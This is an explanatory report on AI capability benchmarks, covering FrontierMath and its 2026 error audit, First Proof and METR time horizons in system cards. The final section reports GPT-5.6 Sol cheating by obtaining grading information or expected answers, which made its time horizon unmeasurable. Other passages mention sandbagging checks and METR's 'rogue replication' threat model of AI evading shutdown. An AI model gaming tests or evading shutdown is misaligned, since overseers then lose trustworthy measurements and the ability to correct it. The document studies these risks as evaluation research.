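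Mathematicians who wrote the problems have looked at how the models solved them. Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology, saw GPT-5.2 Pro solve one of his problems in January and suggested a harder formulation. Epoch AI reports that the model solved that too, and it probably hadn't memorised the answer, because the new version had only just been proposed. Ken Ono, a number theorist, was generally favourable about a solution to one of his problems but found its written explanation not rigorous enough. Jay Pantone, who works on combinatorics, said that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. A model can do this by computing many small cases, finding a pattern and submitting the number that fits.

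By September, henry reports, Astra had solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. This problem was also one of Pantone's, and he found Astra's solution quite close to his own. The close match is encouraging if Epoch AI had held the problem out, but less so if OpenAI had Pantone's solution, and henry does not say which was the case.

### Results on fresh mathematics

FrontierMath gives credit for final answers, but research mathematicians mostly need proofs. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, mathematicians started First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, in response to AI companies' growing fixation on advanced mathematics as a benchmark for their products. In the second round, earlier in 2026, the best system got six or seven of ten problems basically right.

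First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the October round. Mathematicians submit problems they have solved in their own research but whose solutions they have not made public. The solutions are at most 12 pages long, and the organisers choose ten problems after a first round of refereeing. Each AI system gets one attempt at each problem, with no human help. About 30 experts judge the results without knowing which system wrote each one, and give separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Developers cannot have trained on these solutions, and a system earns no credit for merely guessing the right number.

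First Proof (2026) reports that Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems in the October test, two more than the OpenAI model in the previous round. Its attempts cost $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that combines Astra with models from Anthropic and Google, solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one of the five systems. But the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and they gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative marks for exposition.

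The gap between 98% on FrontierMath and seven out of ten on First Proof can't measure how much FrontierMath overstates a model's ability, because the two tests differ in too many ways. First Proof requires complete proofs, and its problems may be harder. It also has only ten problems, so a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93% could plausibly score seven. The result is more useful as evidence that a model with a near-perfect FrontierMath score can also prove most of a set of new research results, for less than $4 a problem.

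A model can score well on familiar benchmarks and still do poorly at research mathematics. One of the October systems ran on Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The attempt cost about $2,000, and all the system's submissions contained major errors. Epoch AI had estimated in May that downloadable models were only about four months behind the leading ones on general benchmarks, but the referees thought this one was generally less capable at research mathematics than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then ten months old.

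First Proof also takes money from AI companies. Its listed funding includes unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and support from Google's charitable arm and the US defence research agency DARPA. Unlike in the original FrontierMath arrangement, no sponsor owns the problems. After grading, First Proof publishes the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the logs, so outsiders can check the result.

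In August 2026 OpenAI also released Astra's solutions to ten long-open problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, called them "big news". Bloom had criticized a similar claim in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. He called that announcement a dramatic misrepresentation because the model had only found existing solutions in papers he did not know about.

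OpenAI followed in October 2026 with results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Astra fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to get these results, so the full solutions amount to roughly 6% of what the model tried. Forecasters need to know how many problems were tried, because a company can get a longer list of successes by trying more of them. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved 3% of a fixed set of 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each.

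The improvement on FrontierMath carried over to new mathematics, including problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. Models that had only memorized benchmark answers could not have solved these problems.

### Mathematics compared with other abilities

Epoch AI also uses single-field versions of the ECI to measure how far a model's mathematics has moved ahead of its other abilities. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, each version keeps the general index's estimates of how difficult each benchmark is and how steeply its scores rise with ability, but re-estimates the model's ability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model with the usual balance of strengths would score about the same in every field.

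Astra's balance between mathematics and software engineering is unusual. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a general ECI of 166, the highest at the time, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra also set a record in mathematics, with 170, but its 164 in software engineering was three points below Fable 5.1's.

Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores are six points apart on the ECI scale. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out about 14 months earlier. At that pace, six points represent roughly four months of progress. The mathematics score is presumably based partly on FrontierMath, so it is not an independent check on that benchmark. A model's ability is also harder to measure precisely when it answers nearly every question correctly.

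Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's Claude had done better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores would suggest. The mathematics gap was closing by May 2026, when the two latest Opus models' mathematics scores were within a point of their general level.

This contrast is some evidence that developers' choices shape the scores. The two companies' models have similar overall ability but different profiles, and Anthropic's pattern has lasted for several generations. The obvious explanation is that each company trains harder on what it cares about most, but neither has published the training records that would confirm or refute this. OpenAI described targeted training for professional work when it launched Astra, but gave no comparable account of its mathematics training.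 Even if OpenAI did put unusual effort into mathematics, it may have wanted a model that could do research, with the FrontierMath score as a by-product.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to training. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, argues that software can verify mathematical work and that developers can easily generate huge amounts of practice material. He expects progress in mathematics to generalise less than people hope. Most jobs offer neither advantage; nobody can, for example, generate a million correct legal strategies and have a program confirm each one.

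The other results from the Astra launch partly support him. Astra improved on Sol in many areas outside mathematics, but very unevenly. Its score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. But it gained less than 1.5 points on DeepSWE, another software test, and less than 0.5 points on LifeSciBench, a life sciences test. Claude Fable 5.1 trailed Astra by almost ten points on FrontierMath but beat it by almost eight on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects.

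The size of the overall gain depends on who averages the tests and how. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9 on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, which would mean almost no general progress. In a September comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra seven points above Sol and level with Fable 5.1, probably because it had changed the tests in the index. It also found Astra about 90 Elo points better than Sol at long office tasks, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Office work, unlike mathematics, has no answer key, so this result is modest evidence against Marcus's argument.

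OpenAI's 2025 statement that FrontierMath gains reflect general reasoning was partly right, because its models became more able across many kinds of work as their FrontierMath scores rose. But their mathematics improved faster, so a forecast that projected the FrontierMath curve onto other work would have been too high. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*, 2026). None of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that had solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

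## The 2026 audit of FrontierMath and its replacements

Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores during 2026 came from repairs to the benchmark. More than two-fifths of the problems contained errors, so models had been losing points for correct answers. Developers did not cause these errors, which lowered scores, whereas training towards a benchmark tends to inflate them.

### The audit

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores once people had checked the flagged problems. On 12 June it released a corrected version 2, having found errors in 42% of the problems.

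| | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as small but critical. Even a small error can invalidate a problem, because a program compares the model's answer with a single official one. In January, for example, Epoch AI discovered that it had misstated one of the public problems. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but the official answer was for the question the author had meant to ask.

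At release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% but cautiously assumed 10%, a quarter of the rate the 2026 audit found.

Epoch AI had been collecting errors as it came across them, which works badly while models are weak. A weak model would fail most of the faulty problems even if they were correct, so its failures do not reveal the errors. Epoch AI also kept the problems private so that the answers would not leak, which probably made errors harder to find because many mathematicians who might have spotted them could not see the problems.

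### The hidden ceiling

If faulty problems never earned points, a perfect model could have solved only 31 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, or 62%. On the 48 private problems that Epoch AI normally used, the limit was about 60%, assuming that all 19 faulty problems were private. Readers could not see this limit in the scores, so a model at 50% seemed to have half the test left to solve when it had already solved about five-sixths of the problems that could earn a point.

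Suppose that a model can solve a share *s* of the problems, and that errors block credit on a share *e* of them. If errors are equally common in easy and hard problems, then roughly

$$\text{score} = s(1 - e)$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It solved 18 of the 48 private problems, but only about 29 of the 48 were sound, so it could probably solve around 62% of sound problems like these.

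The ceiling also casts doubt on an experiment from October 2025, in which Epoch AI tried to find out how much of Tiers 1-3 the models of the time could solve. It ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, but each doubling of the runs added less than the one before. Across all the model runs Epoch AI had on file, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that more runs would leave that share below 70%. Of the remaining 30%, it attributed 10 percentage points to errors in the problems and concluded that the other 20 were probably problems too hard for the models of the time.

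The audit found errors in 128 of the problems in Tiers 1-3. Depending on how many of those were among the ten public problems, between 162 and 172 of the private ones were sound, and models had already solved 165. They had either solved nearly all the sound problems or earned points on some faulty ones whose official answers happened to be right, and probably some of both. Epoch AI had also given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Wrong official answers would produce that result however good the model was. Errors in the test probably accounted for much of the apparent limit on the models' performance.

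### Old and new scores

Score levels changed the most. Epoch AI reported that all scores rose and that Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1-3 and 88% on Tier 4.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly scored 35% on the old Tier 4 and 73% on the new one, though Epoch AI's newsletter gives neither figure. The percentages correspond to 17 of 48 problems and 30 of 41, a gain of 13 correct answers. The audit removed seven faulty problems, which by itself would have raised the score to 41%, and corrected 12 others. If GPT-5.5 then solved the corrected problems at the same rate as the sound ones, it would have reached about 59%. Even if it had solved all 12, it would have reached only 71%, so the audit's changes alone would not fully explain the reported increase.

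The audit can therefore explain nearly all of the reported rise. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that solved six problems each, but not the same six. A change in the model's settings could also have contributed.

Epoch AI found that models ranked in a similar order on both versions. The formula predicts this, because errors spread evenly over the problems reduce every model's score by the same proportion. They also reduce the gaps between models, so close rankings on the old Tier 4 depended on about 29 working problems.

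On the old scale, progress would have appeared to slow as models neared the ceiling, even if they were improving as fast as ever. Joining the old scores to the new ones has the opposite effect, making progress appear to leap in June 2026. OpenAI's launch claim for GPT-5.2, about 15% on Tier 4, was based on 7 problems out of 48. Out of the 29 sound problems, 7 would have been 24%, which is a fairer starting point for a comparison with GPT-6 Astra's 98%.

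Forecasts of scores on the original problems are also hard to judge. Epoch AI had projected that a model would reach 70% on Tiers 1-3 in the first half of 2026. Fable 5 scored above 70% on the corrected problems in June, but even a perfect model would probably have scored below 70% on the original ones.

The errors also weaken the main check on whether OpenAI benefited from its access to the problems. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see (25%) and 11 of the 20 held-out ones (55%), which would suggest that access did not help. However, Epoch AI's published totals do not show how the 19 faulty problems were divided between the two groups. If all 19 were among those OpenAI could see, the model solved 7 of the 9 sound problems there (78%), a higher rate than on the held-out problems. If the faults were spread evenly, its rate on the held-out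 problems is still much higher. Separate scores for each group on the corrected problems would be much better evidence.

### Saturation of Tier 4

The corrected Tier 4 was nearly saturated the day it came out. Fable 5 had already solved 36 of its 41 private problems, and by September Astra had solved 40. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 87% to almost 100% could plausibly solve 40. A much better successor could solve only one more problem, so the test can no longer rank the best models or show how fast they are improving.

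Models got there quickly. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro in 2025, all models together had solved only nine Tier 4 problems.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argued on Epoch AI's podcast that a saturated benchmark is not a problem, because even one that models complete on the day of its release reduces uncertainty about what they can do. Astra's score does show that models can now answer nearly any question of this type, but forecasting further progress requires a test that models mostly fail. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, said on the same podcast that such tests cost more as models improve, but that the information is also worth more.

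### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's replacements use questions that no mathematician has answered, so they have no existing solutions that could leak or official answers that could be wrong. According to its *FrontierMath* announcement, Epoch AI released a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems in early 2026 with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It expanded the collection to 50 problems in July.

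Working mathematicians propose the problems, and a board of three mathematicians rates each one's importance, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough". The solution to every problem is hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Nobody had found one, but a computer can check a candidate quickly. The mathematician who contributes a problem also develops a program, called a verifier, to check solutions. Epoch AI gives each leading model four attempts.

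The list of problems is fixed in advance to show how many were tried. Epoch AI calls this number a denominator, and AI companies often leave it out of their own announcements. In June, however, Epoch AI stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website.

Verifiers, like official answers, can be faulty. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their verifiers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough, and later removed another because any solution might be too large to check. Scores also have a new ceiling, because a verifier can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution it could accept, so a perfect system might solve only 30 to 45 of the 50. Unlike with the old Tier 4, Epoch AI disclosed this limit from the start.

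The choice of problems affects the results more than the checking does. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* celebrated the solution of a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian and a co-author had failed to prove since 2019. Epoch AI later dropped the problem as not notable enough in hindsight. In March it had dropped another problem, which AI had also solved, because a solution would not be worth publishing. Both decisions may have been right, but if Epoch AI reconsiders a problem's importance mainly after AI has solved it, the collection will understate AI's success.

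Deciding who solved a problem is also difficult. By the end of July AI had solved three problems, according to that month's issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In August a team of three people and Claude found the Hadamard matrix, and Epoch AI provisionally credited AI. It credited humans with another problem that month, although one of them said it would be practically impossible to separate their reasoning from the AI's. In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases. With so few solutions, relabeling two or three could completely change the apparent trend.

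Developers' effort can also influence results on unsolved problems. OpenAI remains the only buyer of the verifiers. It could use them to check thousands of private attempts, or to reward a model in training for getting closer to a solution. Any solution found this way would still be real mathematics, but it would not show how often the model succeeds on problems that receive ordinary effort.

### FrontierMath Erdős

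FrontierMath Erdős keeps effort equal by giving every model one attempt at each of its 68 conjectures, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The model has no internet access and must submit a proof or disproof in Lean. Thomas Bloom chose the conjectures from the 652 unsolved problems in his Erdős database. To qualify, a conjecture had to be one whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

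In the first results, from 1 September 2026, Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. One of Astra's solutions was about adding every pair in a set of *n* whole numbers and counting the different primes that divide the sums. Erdős and a colleague had proved that this count grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*. In 16 hours and for $247, Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*, which is a much faster rate.

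Astra's lead is more secure than a score of two problems to none would normally be. If two equally good models had solved two problems between them, the chance that a particular one had solved both would be about one in four, so the score alone is weak evidence that Astra is better. But Adamczewski and Bloom also ran further attempts, and Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. A model of equal ability would very likely have solved them in its single attempt.

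The score depends heavily on the budget. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so Epoch AI calculated the model's costs using Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1931, but the attempt cost $405 at Astra's actual prices and did not count. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

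Requiring Lean proofs prevents most marking errors. The checking software accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, so a model cannot pass by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians care about, as SiliconANGLE pointed out about OpenAI's results. Epoch AI took 50 of the statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains and had AI write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. A mistranslated conjecture would be equivalent to a wrong official answer, but anyone can now inspect the statements and report errors.

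The Lean requirement also makes models look weaker than they are. A model may find a proof and then run out of money translating it into Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

Bloom acknowledges that the selection reflects personal taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. One new idea about these sets could conceivably solve all seven and raise a model's score by ten percentage points, though Bloom would find that surprising. Three more conjectures give different answers to the question of how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. A proof of any one would disprove the other two.

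The paper names no funder for the benchmark. No developer has special access to its 68 public problems, but every developer can target them. Epoch AI's benchmark page records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, or 25%, by 29 October, many in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The gap between 3% and 25% is partly due to solvers being able to spend more than $300 a problem.

Those published solutions may end up in the training data of future models. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop problems that were solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. For a model trained after October, that would leave 51 problems and remove both of Astra's successes, lowering its score from 3% to zero. Models could still be compared fairly, but each round of removals would take away the successes that a forecaster needs to draw a trend.

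## How METR's time horizons entered announcements and system cards

Developers can run FrontierMath themselves and announce the score, but time horizons entered their documents as evidence about safety. METR tests new models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. After Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, METR began to report one for many of the models it tested. It posted a horizon for o3 on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. That August, OpenAI included one in its GPT-5 system card.

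### Where the figures appeared

The last column gives the date on which METR added each model to its public page.

| Model | Launch | Horizon in the system card | On METR's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 6 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 19 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | None in the section on AI self-improvement | 10 April 2026 |
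| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April 2026 | None in the section on autonomy | 8 May 2026 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the model's time horizon in a section on METR's three-week tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR's own page lists a horizon two minutes longer than the system card's. o3's horizon was an hour and a half. OpenAI presented GPT-5's figure as reassurance, reporting METR's view that the model's abilities "seem far from sufficient" to pose the dangers METR was checking for.

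OpenAI gave customers and safety readers different numbers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. The launch post, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), reports that OpenAI saw the model "work on tasks for more than 24 hours" in internal tests. It has no METR figure and refers readers to the system card for outside evaluations. The system card gives METR's time horizon estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

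The two numbers are compatible because the 24 hours is how long the model ran, while the horizon is based on how long tasks take humans. But OpenAI did not report the number of day-long runs or their success rate, so a customer could not tell how often such a run succeeds.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Anthropic wrote in the system card that METR and Epoch AI had tested the model before release and that it had used their findings in its risk assessment. METR first published the estimate in May. Alex Albert, an Anthropic employee, then publicised it in a social media post titled *Claude Mythos Preview Early Snapshot Achieves Over 2x Time Horizon*.

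### A short horizon as evidence of safety

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two dangers. One was that AI might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, which could set off a runaway acceleration in AI progress. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems get the money and computers they need to run without humans, and evade attempts to shut them down. Either could begin inside a company before it releases anything, so METR tried to show that the models OpenAI might build over the next six months would also be safe.

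METR began by checking that the new model was on trend. It then projected the trend forward. If a horizon of *h* doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

$$h_{\text{later}} = h \times 2^{m/d}$$

METR allowed that OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model for about two months, which makes *m* about 7.5 for the end of April 2026. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, the horizon would reach about 6 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 10 hours if it doubled every four. METR's actual calculation also varied the starting horizon and the growth rate within their margins of error, and took a result near the top of the range, 13 hours 25 minutes, as the worst case. Because other reasonable methods would give somewhat different answers, METR used 20 hours as its upper limit.

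Finally, METR argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still not be dangerous in these ways. Such a model would fail about half the time at jobs like rebuilding an old video game just by playing it. Its 80% horizon would probably be only about a quarter as long. METR also argued that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation. Engineers who spend more than a tenth of their former coding time checking the AI's code cannot become ten times as fast, however quickly the AI works.

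METR added that test results usually make models look more capable than they are. Models that could solve hour-long programming tasks still made disastrous mistakes when they had to keep a vending machine stocked. In METR's trial with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025, AI tools brought little or no productivity gain, although the best models already had time horizons of about an hour.

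Unlike the projection, the 20-hour limit is based on judgement rather than data, because nobody has measured the horizon of a model with the dangerous abilities. METR also acknowledged that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months, that a technical breakthrough could break the trend, and that it had not verified OpenAI's assurances about the model's training. It had also pointed out in the GPT-5 assessment that if a test just before launch revealed a serious risk, the best time for precautions would already have passed.

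### The 20-hour limit in 2026

The margin shrank quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. In March, only four months after calling a 20-hour horizon unlikely within six months, METR tested Claude Mythos Preview and could not rule out that it had reached 20 hours, because the interval for its horizon extended far beyond that. These results do not refute METR's projection, which was for OpenAI's models. METR had also changed its tasks in January, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Lengthening the projection's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by the same proportion gives about 21 hours, which Mythos Preview did not clearly exceed.

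METR could not have confirmed it either. To find the longest horizon its tasks could measure in November 2025, METR constructed a hypothetical model that matched the best real model's performance on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without some tasks that METR suspected were faulty. Even the improved 2026 task suite was unreliable above 16 hours. The suite could show that a model's horizon was well below 20 hours, which was enough for GPT-5, but it could not show whether a much better model's horizon was just below 20 hours or far above it. METR later added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on them by November 2026.

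Anthropic had run into the same difficulty with its own tests. It used to give models research tasks and treat failure as evidence that a model could not greatly accelerate AI research. It expressed several of the pass marks in hours of human work, much as METR does. Mythos Preview passed every 4-hour and 8-hour mark and two of the three 40-hour marks, and Anthropic wrote that the tasks no longer showed that a model was unable to greatly accelerate AI research.

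Anthropic turned to the judgement of people who worked with its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, notes that the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it.

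Anthropic also used its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that its models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the change. It concluded from interviews with its researchers that people had made the advances behind this speedup with little help from AI. Readers cannot check those interviews the way they can check a projected time horizon against later measurements. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

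OpenAI kept the older form of argument for GPT-5.4 but used its own tests. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concludes from three evaluations that the model lacks the abilities of a good mid-career research engineer. In one, a model has to diagnose problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The best score by any OpenAI model was about 8%.

### The same horizon as a launch claim

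Buyers of programming assistants want a high time horizon, although a low one is more reassuring in a safety assessment. Within days of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max launch, an online commentary, *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, called METR's figure from the safety discussion "a new high on the METR graph". METR and OpenAI had offered the same figure as evidence that the model was an unremarkable step forward.

A launch claim is misleading if the time horizon is too high, but a safety argument fails if it is too low, so METR spent much of its report on ways it might have underestimated the model. Its alternative estimates show that the result depends heavily on the method.

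| How METR calculated the horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| With OpenAI's Codex software (preliminary, on a different set of tasks) | Under 1 hour |
| Standard method | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting cheating as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |

OpenAI could not choose which figure in this table to report, because METR ran the test and picked the method in advance. A company free to choose would be tempted to use the top figure in a safety document and the bottom one in its marketing. The differences between the figures are small compared with the confidence interval, and METR judged that none of them would change its conclusion.

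The top row is surprising because Codex is the product in which OpenAI sells the model. OpenAI's launch post attributed much of the model's ability to work for long periods to compaction, which condenses the record of earlier work so that the model can continue past its usual memory limit. METR found no improvement from compaction. The result means that a time horizon describes a model running in METR's software, which customers do not use. It doesn't show that customers were getting a poor product, because METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work.

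A developer could still lower its model's result, perhaps by training the model to hide an ability. METR asked OpenAI to confirm that it had not suppressed any relevant abilities, and looked through the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. METR found none, though it called its evidence weak. A low result could help a company avoid a risk threshold, but it would not help the company advertise a long time horizon. OpenAI had both interests. Its communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before publication.

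Developers also decide which of METR's results to advertise. Albert chose the 80% horizon, which was more than twice as long for Mythos Preview as for the next best model. On the 50% horizon, Albert could safely have claimed only that Mythos Preview's was at least a third longer than Opus 4.6's, at 16 hours or more against 12. The 80% comparison was more flattering but probably also sounder, since it depends on shorter tasks, of which METR has more.

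### Control of the test

OpenAI measured o3's FrontierMath score itself, but no developer can measure its own models' time horizons because METR keeps most of its tasks private. When METR tests downloadable models, it uses only hosting companies that agree not to store the data.

METR says that to measure a model's time horizon, its staff first arrange access to the model and try it on a small set of practice tasks to find the software that suits it best. They then start about 1,000 runs on the main tasks. The runs should take a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review suspicious runs. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

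A developer can therefore have a horizon ready for launch day only if it gives METR access before release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Otherwise, METR publishes the horizon after most of the launch coverage is over. OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added its horizon on 4 February. For GPT-5.4, the delay was 36 days. These delays have little effect on the long-run trend, because METR plots each model by its release date, but they make horizons less useful as advertising. That may have protected the measure from some of the pressure that FrontierMath has faced.

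METR also skips some models. After its May 2026 update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. METR says that its capacity is limited and that it tends to prioritize measurements that will help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. If it keeps to this policy, a developer cannot hide a disappointing time horizon the way it can leave a poor FrontierMath score out of a launch post. But requiring confidence may exclude the models that forecasters most want to know about. METR had no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model's cheating made its time horizon unmeasurable. Random gaps would only make the trend noisier, but if METR is more likely to lack a number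 for the strongest models, the highest published horizon will understate what the best models can do.

The published FrontierMath record, by contrast, probably overstates models' performance, because developers choose which scores to announce and can use generous settings, as OpenAI did with o3. Epoch AI's own tests partly correct for this.

### Investors and commentators

Investors have used METR's graph to predict much larger changes than METR has measured. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital called the performance of long-running AI agents the one exponential curve to bet on. The firm's article *2026* assumes that time horizons double about every seven months, and predicts that agents will reliably complete work that takes a human expert a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. It also says readers will soon be able to "hire" an agent.

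Sequoia's date for a day's work is reasonable if "reliably" means 80% of the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes in November 2025. Reaching eight hours takes four doublings, which at Sequoia's rate of one every seven months gives March 2028. At the faster rate that METR measured from 2023 onwards, one doubling every 131 days, they would take until spring 2027. On the 50% measure, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the month after Sequoia made its prediction.

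Very little evidence supports the later dates. A century of work, at 2,000 hours a year, is 12,500 times as long as the 16 hours at which METR's suite became unreliable, and nobody can time a person on a task of that length. METR also cautions that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a professional's daily job. One reason is that METR's tasks have clear goals, whereas most jobs involve other people and less clear measures of success. Sequoia's idea of hiring an agent depends on this difference being small.

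Anthropic described its prospects to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main takeaways from the filing. None mentions a time horizon, though the filing may still cite one. One takeaway is that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

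METR had started measuring horizons in safety assessments partly to warn of that same ability. Ten days after the filing, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive private information from Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

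## GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating made its time horizon unmeasurable

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it widely. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the model's time horizon, ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270, but endorsed none of them. Sol had cheated so often that the estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating.

### The three estimates

In some of the runs that METR counted as cheating, Sol obtained information about how METR would mark the task or about the expected answer, instead of solving the problem. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR had already reported in June 2025 that recent models were trying to get impossibly high scores by cheating.

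| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the longest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The two intervals overlap between 13 and 40 hours, but this doesn't make that range especially likely, because METR calculated both from mostly the same runs.

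Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that Sol would have failed all of them if it had been unable to cheat. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed all of them, and leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well as in its honest runs.

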